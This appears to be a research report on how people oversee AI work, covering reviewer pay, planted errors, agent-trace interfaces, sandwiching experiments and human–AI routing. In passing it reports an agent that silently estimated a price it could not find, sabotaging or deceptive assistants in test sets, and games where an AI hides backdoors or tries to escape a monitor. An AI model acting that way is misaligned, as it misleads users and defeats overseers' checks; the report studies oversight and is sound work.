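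Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the cost grows without limit as faults become rarer. If pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, as in the example. For more elaborate rules, the proven minimum grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*, so reducing faults from 5% to 0.5% raises it by about 77% for a reviewer who values every dollar equally. The paradox could therefore be milder than the $250 bonus suggests, although proving a minimum doesn't show that any rule achieves it.

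Yin and colleagues propose planting faults and paying a bonus only for catching those. If 5% of items contain a planted fault, reviewers catch 80% of the planted faults they check, and each catch earns $25, then checking an item earns $1 on average (0.05 × 0.8 × $25), however rarely the AI itself makes mistakes. The organiser pays only about $1 per item in bonuses. This works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted faults, so Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers slightly or reusing its past mistakes.

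The model assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, which seems wrong for people who screen for cancer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that intrinsic motivation also reduces misses of rare targets in the laboratory. Pay does help. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, but rarity affected their searches more than reward did.

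According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon expect some firms to delay better AI, trust it without review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A more attractive option is an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because reviewers then know where to look for errors.

### Making an agent's work easier to check

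An organiser can change what the reviewer sees instead of finding a more capable or alert reviewer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent uses a web browser and shows a trace, or record, of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

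In the first study, participants ran the agent on three tasks and could correct it as it worked. They and the agent got one of nine attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when collecting tuna recipes, and ten of twelve when comparing an aquarium's annual passes with day tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent's trace contained details of its work, but participants found it long and repetitive.

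The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Right verdicts on faulty answers | Right verdicts on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
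| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because the plan it shows can look sensible even when a step was carried out badly. But each type of summary had its own three tasks, so easier tasks may partly explain the checklist's results.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Average accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference too small to be meaningful. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 faulty answers with either interface, and that the difference in accuracy came from two false alarms with the ordinary one.

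When participants caught a fault, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old. When they missed one, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The green ticks may have reassured them, since the researchers had based the checklist on the agent's own account, including its mistakes. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the difference in confidence was only just statistically significant. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have hidden a benefit of the new interface for people who wouldn't do so.

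Across all answers, the new interface cut participants' time by only 5%, and they still missed nearly half of the faults. The study therefore only weakly supports redesigning the interface instead of choosing the reviewer. It does suggest that a summary should show what the agent assumed and what it couldn't find. Participants valued this information, and a list of completed steps leaves it out.

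### Repeated requests for approval

Magentic-UI also asks for approval before taking an irreversible action. Some participants wanted to suggest an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting the action, and two wanted the agent to group its questions into a single interruption. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

The sessions lasted an hour, too short to show whether people approve more carelessly after hundreds of requests. The search experiments give some reason to expect that they do. A user who has approved fifty harmless requests is in much the same position as someone who has searched fifty pictures without a target, and may press the usual button before thinking.

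Fleck and Mitroff's participants could correct such slips because a wrong answer had no immediate effect. Approving a payment has one, so the system would have to hold the payment for a few seconds after the click and let the user cancel it. Making people wait before they click looks less promising, given the laboratory results on forced delays. If the system asked only about risky steps, a larger share of requests would deserve refusal, which should keep people more alert, but the agent would take the other steps unchecked.

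### Measuring a reviewer's present state

Review time is the easiest signal to record. Ten seconds on a thousand-line change shows that nobody read it, but less extreme times are hard to interpret. The English experts sped up without finding fewer cancers, and in Norway faster reading accounted for only about 17% of the fall in cancers found. Long times don't prove care either, because Dewis and colleagues found that people took slightly longer to report that a target was absent when their minds had wandered.

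Position in the session is also easy to record, but it can reflect the order of the queue. Norwegian radiologists found 93.2% of the cancers in the first three cases of a batch and 83.7% after the 66th. Backmann et al. suspect that coworkers had sometimes pointed out suspicious cases, which the radiologists then read first. Someone who compared only the raw figures would have blamed fatigue for much of that gap. Position also doesn't show how long a reviewer slept the night before. According to a conference abstract from SPIE, a society for optics research, less experienced radiologists who had slept six hours or less scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 for those who had slept longer.

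Planted errors measure the catch rate directly. Many countries require airport screening systems to project fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, and operators whose monthly score is too low must retrain. But a monthly score is a poor measure of accuracy on a particular afternoon. As calculated earlier, ten planted errors measure a catch rate near 80% only to within about 25 points. If one item in 20 contains a planted error, collecting ten takes 200 items, by which time the reviewer may have tired and recovered.

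Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 25 of 250 displays contained a real target, and the researchers added 50 displays with planted ones. This raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and a later experiment suggested that the higher share helped, rather than the feedback. A score measured with planted errors will therefore be too high for a reviewer who goes back to work without them, and may be too high for faults that don't resemble them. An organiser who relies on these scores should keep planting errors after the measurement ends, and vary them.

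## Testing overseers who know less than the model

An organiser can plant an error only where somebody already knows the right verdict. Planting errors gets harder as models come to know more than their reviewers. Sandwiching avoids this problem by recruiting experts who could judge the work themselves but keeping them out of it until the end.

Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra's example was GPT-3, a language model trained on so much text about illness that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, though it didn't do so reliably. Some people know less about a task than such a model does, and others know more. The researchers try to help the first group reach the same judgements as the second.

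### How a sandwiching experiment works

| | What they know | What they see | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | What the task requires, but not enough to do it reliably | The question and the model's replies, but nothing from the experts | Try to get answers they can trust |
| Model | Most of what the task needs | The question and the non-experts' messages | Answers and explains, sometimes wrongly |
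| Experts | Enough to judge the result | The finished work | Score it |

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts question or retrain the model until they are convinced it does the task well. The experts then compare the result with what the same model achieves under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the method and start again. They want a method that non-experts could get right the first time, with no expert to correct them. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the model should not be trained on any data from the experts, since the experiment would otherwise partly measure the experts' contribution.

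If non-experts score *U* unaided and *A* with the method, and experts score *E*, the share of the gap that the method closes is

(*A* − *U*) / (*E* − *U*)

Non-experts who improve from 50% to 70% on a task where experts score 90% have closed half the gap. That result is hard to interpret without the model's own score. If the model alone scores 75%, the non-experts would have scored higher by copying its answers.

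A sandwiching score measures assisted capacity, which is how often a person reaches the right verdict with the model's help. Organisers need this figure if their reviewers will have the same help at work, but they can't assume it holds without the model or with a different one. Unaided scores can't replace it, because someone who knows little law may be good at questioning a model about law, and someone who knows more may trust the model too readily.

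### An encouraging result from 2022

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant that is very weak by today's standards. The questions came from two sets, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is drawn largely from practice exams for school, university and the professions. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which the model was given in full. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five.

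| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people alone or the model alone, and they closed 55% of the gap to experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY.

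These figures come from only four people per question set. Each group started with five, but one person in each scored far above the rest without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). The researchers excluded both because the experiment required participants who lacked the relevant knowledge or skill. This removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which wouldn't be available in real oversight, although their accuracy hardly improved between the first and second halves of the work.

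Confidence was a poor guide to which answers could be accepted without an expert's check. When the four people's combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. An organiser who sent only the doubtful answers to an expert would have accepted about 16 wrong answers out of 84.

### Answering what you know and copying the rest

Participants told Bowman and colleagues that they cross-examined the model, for example by clearing its memory and asking about each answer option separately. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) examined the transcripts to see whether such questioning was associated with better answers. On MMLU, it was associated with worse ones. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the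 averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, conversation length made no clear difference.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that on MMLU people often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The transcripts don't prove this, because a careful person would also spend longer on hard questions and still get more of them wrong. But simple arithmetic shows their explanation could account for the whole result.

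Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. Their unaided score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 57.2% means that *k* is about 43%. If they now copy the model whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions too, they will score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 75.6%

The participants scored 75.4%. The calculation matches this score partly by luck, since real people don't know exactly what they know, but it shows that a team can beat both its members by 18 points without anyone checking a claim. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, about five points below the participants' actual score. Checking may explain the difference, because participants asked the model for quotations and searched the story for them, while on MMLU they had no text to search.

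The gain from copying is *k* × (1 − *m*), where *m* is the model's accuracy on questions the person can already answer. It was large in 2022 because the model often failed on things people knew. If a newer model gets 98% of those questions right, the gain falls to less than one point, and the person still can't tell when the model is wrong about anything else. A team can therefore score well without anyone verifying anything. To find out whether reviewers are verifying answers, an organiser has to measure how often they catch the model's wrong answers, preferably on questions they couldn't have answered alone.

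### Chatting with a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own, on questions that few participants could answer unaided. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language, and each had two options. The researchers chose questions so that the model was right on 75% of them, but told participants only that it was right most of the time.

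In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, chatting with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options. The instructions included the questioning techniques that earlier participants had recommended.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before the chat | 55% |
| Participants after the chat | 71% |
| Those who read no arguments | 69% |
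| Those who read both arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The chat helped, but participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answer every time. Reading both arguments didn't significantly raise overall accuracy. It did make people more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. Telling some participants about a £6 bonus for questioning techniques that another AI could imitate successfully didn't help.

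Accuracy alone understates how useful these participants were, as it did for the careful reviewer at the start of this report. Each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, a catch rate of 38%. The overall score of 71% implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, or roughly 103. Copying the model would have avoided those false alarms but caught none of its errors. The participants' judgement was therefore worth having if a false acceptance does more than about 1.4 times the harm of a false alarm.

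However, not all of the 72 were real catches. In 20 of them, the model had changed its mind and supported the right answer during the chat. In another 12, participants had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules, or apparently clicked an option by mistake. That leaves 40 cases, or 21%, in which people got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

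### Twenty minutes of web research

Participants in the chat study spent a median of seven minutes per question and could not check the model's claims against other sources. The second study gave people more time, better pay and access to the internet. In it, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, they read an answer written by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, then researched it online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look into.

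The group with the suggested questions scored 73%, not significantly different from the 74% scored by the group without them. Among the 67 people in the first wave, the suggestions slightly but significantly lowered accuracy. The remaining 39 had revised instructions and a $15 bonus for each right answer, and for them the suggestions made no clear difference. Experts who reviewed GPT-4's wrong answers thought that only 39% of its suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

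Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence in the wrong ones rose less. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, quotes participants' explanations. One had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another couldn't follow the legal material and leaned towards the AI because it was usually correct.

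Some of this is reasonable. Suppose that 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and never for right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident in an answer and finds no contradiction should become 81% confident, and will sometimes be wrong. But anyone who finds a contradiction should drop to zero, so average confidence across the wrong answers should fall from 75% to 57%. In the study it rose, so participants must have missed contradictions they could have found, or given too much weight to details that agreed with the AI. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

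Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, as good as the others, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Luck alone could produce a standard deviation of up to about 6 points on 48 questions, so the assisted scores show hardly any difference in ability between reviewers.

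Ten people are too few to prove the point, but the point matters for matching reviewers to items. An organiser who tests reviewers while they can see the AI's answer may conclude that they are interchangeable, because most of them repeat that answer. Asking for a verdict before showing the answer would reveal more about each reviewer.

Professional experience in medicine or law didn't predict scores either. That result is weak because few participants had such experience. The analysis also pooled all four subjects, so scores in contract law and Lojban would have diluted a doctor's advantage in surgery.

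Recchia and colleagues say that their null results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested. They didn't try multi-round debates, and expert judges might be less easily swayed. Their findings count against the assumption that time, money and a search engine are enough for a layperson to check a specialist's answer.

### Asking users before the model starts

Another response is to get better instructions from non-experts, so that less depends on their checking the result. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried this with people who want a website but can't write a professional specification. Their system divides the project into a tree of small decisions, such as how to display a list. At each branch the user picks or ranks a few options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system updates the remaining questions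 based on the answers, then writes a requirements document.

Zhou and colleagues started from real websites and had AI models write the specification that each imaginary user secretly wanted. They then scored each final document by the share of the specification's requirements it met.

| Model writing the document | No questions to the user | Free conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
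| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline gain of 54% is Gemini's improvement over free conversation, which did worse than asking the user nothing. Compared with asking nothing, Gemini's gain is 19% and Claude's is about 4%.

Nearly all the users were simulated. An AI model given the secret specification played the non-expert in 37 test cases, and another AI did the scoring. One hired non-expert worked through ten cases, and scores also rose as the person answered more questions. A simulated user can consult a complete specification, whereas a real one may not know what they want until they see it.

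The experiment tests whether people can convey their wishes, not whether they can catch a fault. A user who has approved every decision about a login page may still be unable to see that the code behind it is insecure. The "don't know" button is still useful for assigning review, because it records each decision a person doesn't know how to make, and an organiser could send those decisions to someone else. It works only when people realise they don't know. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system may build on an early misunderstanding, and they don't intend it for safety-critical work.

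### Predicting success from the gap in ability

All these experiments test one model at a time. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) look for a rule that predicts how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the model and its overseer grows. They use weaker AI models as overseers instead of people, which lets them test many levels of ability.

They treat oversight as a game and give each side a skill score like a chess player's Elo rating. If the overseer's score is *R* and the other model's is *M*, then

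P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*M* − *R*)/400))

With equal scores the chance is 50%, and an overseer who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

These scores measure skill at one particular game, so the next step is to relate them to general ability, *g*. Engels and colleagues propose a line with two plateaus:

- Below a threshold *g*₁, a player can't really play, and small gains in ability make no difference.
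- Between *g*₁ and *g*₂, skill rises steadily with ability.
- Above *g*₂, the player has mastered the game and further ability adds nothing, as in noughts and crosses.

The upper plateau can matter a lot. Suppose an overseer has a general ability of 1,000 and the model has 1,400, and that between the plateaus each point of ability adds one point of skill for both.

| Ability at which skill stops rising | Skill gap | Overseer's chance |
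|---|---|---|
| 1,400 or more | 400 | 9% |
| 1,200 | 200 | 24% |
| 1,100 | 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50% |

An overseer can therefore compete with a much more capable model on a task simple enough for both to master. In practice, the two sides have separate lines because hiding a fault and finding one are different skills.

Engels and colleagues fitted such lines to four games. Villagers tried to identify a hidden killer in the party game Mafia, a judge decided between two debaters, an auditor looked for a backdoor in a program, and a monitor tried to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story. They then estimated the overseer's chance of success against a model 400 points more capable, allowing the overseer to work through a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. Every link has to succeed, so four links that each succeed 80% of the time give an overall success rate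 of only 41%. With the best number of links, the estimates were 13.5% for Mafia, 51.7% for debate, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape story.

A debate judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so debate's large lead over the other games overstates how well it works. In the backdoor game, more capable attackers won more often only because more of their backdoors worked, and the working backdoors were no harder to spot. A steep rise in attackers' wins with capability can therefore reflect something other than a failure of oversight.

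Recchia and colleagues raise another doubt about the debate results. Stronger judges did better, but the questions were no harder for them, so they may have already known more of the answers. This is the same problem as in the 2022 experiment, but with AI judges.

To apply the model to human reviewers, an organiser would have to measure each reviewer's skill at each kind of review, because a person's skill varies from one kind of fault to another. The organiser might have hoped that a formula would replace this expensive work.

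### Forecasting for new tasks and stronger models

Cotra is fairly optimistic that results from these tests will carry over to more capable models. If a method helps people at several levels of ability in several fields, and no expert knowledge has leaked into it, Cotra sees no particular reason for it to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better.

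The results so far are less encouraging, even across different sets of questions. In 2022, people who chatted with a model scored about ten points above the model's best score, but in Recchia and colleagues' first study, they scored four points below the model. The questions explain part of this difference. A person who scores 55% on two-option questions knows the answer to only about 10% of them, so answering those and copying the model's answers to the rest would have given 77.5%, barely better than the model. Participants scored lower than that. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* similarly notes that an earlier success with AI-assisted fact-checking covered only one field and one type of task.

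Stronger models may also fail in new ways. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of mistakes unlike any that people make, which reviewers may miss even when the fix is easy, and of arguments that people can't follow at all. A reviewer's record on an older model's errors is weak evidence of how well they will handle either problem, especially if training has made the new model more persuasive.

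Sandwiching requires experts who know more than the model, and for some tests there are no longer any. Models now outscore PhD experts on GPQA questions, for example. Researchers can recreate the gap between reviewer and model by giving capable people too little time, as the five-minute limit on QuALITY did, or by hiding some of the facts from them. But a method that helps reviewers who are short of time may not help people who wouldn't recognise the fault even if they had a week. The partial judgements that Yin and colleagues propose could partly replace the missing experts, but only for scoring the model as a whole.

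Researchers could make a more useful forecast by testing the same people with several increasingly strong models on increasingly difficult questions, and recording catches and false alarms separately. Reviewers' overall accuracy can rise even as they catch a smaller share of the model's errors. Participants in the chat study caught 38% of the errors made by a model that was right 75% of the time, and were themselves right 71% of the time. If a later model is right 95% of the time, and reviewers catch only 10% of its errors and reject 2% of its correct answers, their accuracy will rise to about 94%.

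## Deciding whether a human or an AI should judge an item

A reviewer who is right less often than an AI can still correct some of its mistakes. To benefit from this, an organiser has to send people the items they are more likely than the AI to judge correctly and leave the rest to the AI. A method called learning to defer automates that choice.

### The deferral rule

Let *A*(*i*) be the AI's chance of judging item *i* correctly and *H*(*i*) the reviewer's chance, which is their verification capacity on that item. If the AI keeps the item, the chance of a mistake is 1 − *A*(*i*). If the reviewer judges it, the chance is 1 − *H*(*i*). The way to make the fewest mistakes is therefore to pass an item to the reviewer whenever

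*H*(*i*) ≥ *A*(*i*)

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced the first training method that provably leads to this rule, given enough data. The method adds a "defer" option to the labels the AI can choose from. Each training item comes with its correct label and the reviewer's verdict. Training raises the score of the correct label on every item, and the score of "defer" on items the reviewer got right.

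Suppose an item has a 70% chance of being faulty and a 30% chance of being sound, and the reviewer judges 80% of such items correctly. The ideal scores are proportional to these three numbers, so "faulty" gets 39%, "sound" 17% and "defer" 44%. "Defer" scores highest, so the item goes to the reviewer. The method still requires measuring people, because it learns from the reviewer's past verdicts on items with reference labels.

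Reviewers' time also costs money. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which studies passing items from one model to another, accounts for this with a rule that defers an item only when the expected reduction in errors is worth more than the second opinion costs. It also shows that sending an item to the wrong judge raises the chance of error only by the difference between the two judges' chances of error. Routing mistakes therefore add few errors on items where the reviewer and the AI are about equally good.

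The basic rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is a serious flaw when faults are rare. In the earlier queue with 5% faulty items, approving everything was more accurate than careful review. If an AI approves everything because it can't tell which items are faulty, the reviewer will never receive anything under this rule. An organiser who compares expected harm instead will still use the reviewer if false acceptances are harmful enough. The fact-checking and benchmark studies described below measure only accuracy, so they don't show which routing would do the least harm.

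### A threshold on the AI's confidence

A simpler method does not use *H*(*i*). The AI judges every item on which its confidence is above a threshold, and people judge the rest. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) points out that this is a special case of the deferral rule, in which the reviewer's accuracy is known and the same on every item. In practice, reviewers find some items harder than others, as in this invented example with a threshold of 75%.

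| Item | AI's chance | Reviewer's chance | Judge under the full rule | Judge under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of a battle | 98% | 85% | AI | AI |
| Meaning of local slang | 60% | 80% | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Step in a chemical synthesis | 55% | 35% | AI | Reviewer |
| Scam in a friendly message | 90% | 97% | Reviewer | AI |

The full rule averages 82.5% correct. The threshold averages 75.75%, the same as the AI alone, because it gains 20 points on slang and loses 20 on chemistry. Under the threshold, the reviewer also never sees the scam.

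A threshold works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. An AI that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which items to send to a person. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones "metacognitive sensitivity". An organiser who sets the threshold by testing it on labelled items mainly needs the AI to have this ability. The organiser also needs calibration when comparing the AI's confidence with a reviewer's chance of being right, or when using the same threshold on different work.

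People must also be right on some of the items the AI gets wrong. If both judges are right 80% of the time, a perfect router would score 100% if they never fail on the same item, but only 80% if they always fail on the same items. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the "opportunity" as the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong, and the "risk" as the share that the AI gets right and people get wrong. A router is more accurate than the AI alone only if it sends people more opportunity items than risk items. Even a perfect router can beat the better judge only by the smaller of these two shares.

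### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a confidence threshold at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the majority verdict became the reference label.

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of the remaining runs that agreed as its confidence. 475 crowdworkers also judged the sentences without AI help, giving an average of 5.5 verdicts per sentence.

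| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual crowdworkers | 75.1% |
| Majority of crowdworkers | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with crowdworkers judging the 280 least certain items | 89.3% |
| The same, with crowdworkers also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The 280 items were those on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the AI scored 60.5% and the crowdworkers' majority vote scored 71.3%. Both were less accurate on these items than overall, but routing worked because the crowdworkers' accuracy fell much less than the AI's. The appendix gives the crowdworkers' majority vote on all items as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, which is still below the AI's score.

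Sending those items to people produced about 30 more correct verdicts. At the study's average of 25 ratings an hour, 5.5 ratings on each of the 280 items would take about 60 hours, or two hours for each additional correct verdict. Having people judge all 1,918 sentences would take about 420 hours and give a worse result than the AI alone.

The gain over the AI alone was statistically significant, but Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same items they measured the gain on. The gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new items. The choice of threshold is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI.

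### What to show the person who gets the item

Jain and colleagues then compared ten conditions, each with its own crowdworkers. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. Without help, individuals scored 67.3% on the 280 uncertain items. The table shows how each kind of help changed accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

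| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
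| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing people search results with selected evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. With this help, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not fall when it was wrong. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict together raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but misled people when it was wrong. The AI is wrong on about 40% of uncertain items, so showing its verdict on those is especially risky.

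Paying a bonus for accuracy didn't stop this over-reliance. Among people who worked without help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on items the AI had got wrong, but didn't significantly raise overall accuracy.

The 91.3% result came from a further round with evidence, in which enough people judged each item to take a majority vote. Jain and colleagues opened that round to all previous participants and acknowledge that practice may have helped. In a final round, individuals without help scored 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Routing then reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, so practice may explain some of the two-point gain that first seemed to come from evidence.

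Practice also made the most detailed help harmful. In the final round, people who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence scored 70.0% on the uncertain items, while those without help scored 74.1%. The researchers retested only three kinds of help, and the other two made no significant difference. An assistant tested only on newcomers may therefore make experienced reviewers less accurate.

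According to Jain and colleagues' summary of Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 human–AI studies, teams of people and AI often do worse than one of their members would alone, and people find it harder to add anything when the AI is the better judge. Teams are more likely to gain when people outperform the AI, or when the AI does only part of the task. Even if the AI is better overall, routing can help by identifying the items that people still judge better.

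### Nine sources and almost no gain

*Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested whether routing would work as well on other kinds of questions. It used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception by AI assistants. The researchers excluded one source from the routing experiments because the model scored 98.3% on it, leaving 1,586 questions. They used 40% of these to set the thresholds and tested the routing on the other 952.

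| | Fact-checking study | Nine-source study |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Best combination without assistance | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| AI on a low-confidence subset | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People on the same subset | 71.3% | 35.2% |

The gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions out of 952. The study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't show whether routing helped.

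The gain was small partly because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. A perfect router could still have gained nearly nine points, but confidence didn't identify those items. On the low-confidence items, people did slightly worse than the AI, whereas in the fact-checking study they did much better. The thresholds left between 93% and 99% of all items with the AI.

Confidence was least useful when the AI judge had to detect deception. A common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5-mini's AUROC was about 0.5 on three sets of conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. In one set, where the assistant was an agent that might be secretly sabotaging its task, GPT-5-mini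 judged only 59% of cases correctly but remained highly confident. Adjusting the confidence threshold can't catch mistakes like these.

The type of reviewer may also have limited the gain. The participants were laypeople with some experience of evaluating AI, though some questions needed doctoral-level knowledge. Specialists might have corrected more of the model's errors. A newer AI could make routing easier if its confidence were more informative, or harder if it left people fewer errors to correct.

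Assistance failed in much the same way as in the fact-checking study. Showing people the model's two likeliest answers raised individual accuracy on the low-confidence subset from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. When the model's main answer was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

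The researchers also had the model divide each question into subtasks and send people the ones it was unsure about. This helped with questions that required several separate facts, but on the low-confidence deception items, every final answer was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model split the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none of which addressed whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

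### Looking for better routing signals

Shi and colleagues followed this up with 3,957 questions from eight datasets relevant to AI safety. They compared two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with the majority verdict of three crowdworkers. The majority verdict was right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the crowdworkers were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. A router that always chose the correct judge when the two disagreed would therefore have scored 78.0%.

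Routing had more room to improve accuracy than in the nine-source study, partly because the researchers selected datasets that were hard for AI. An AI that is right 95% of the time leaves people at most 5% of items to correct. But routing still didn't help. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of assistance, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two judges alone, even when the researchers picked the best routing method for each combination after seeing the test results.

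Many of the missed corrections were on safety and deception questions. In one dataset, the judge decides whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a task. On tasks with clearly specified steps, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. When Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time the researchers asked, the router counted that consistency as confidence and left the item with Sonnet.

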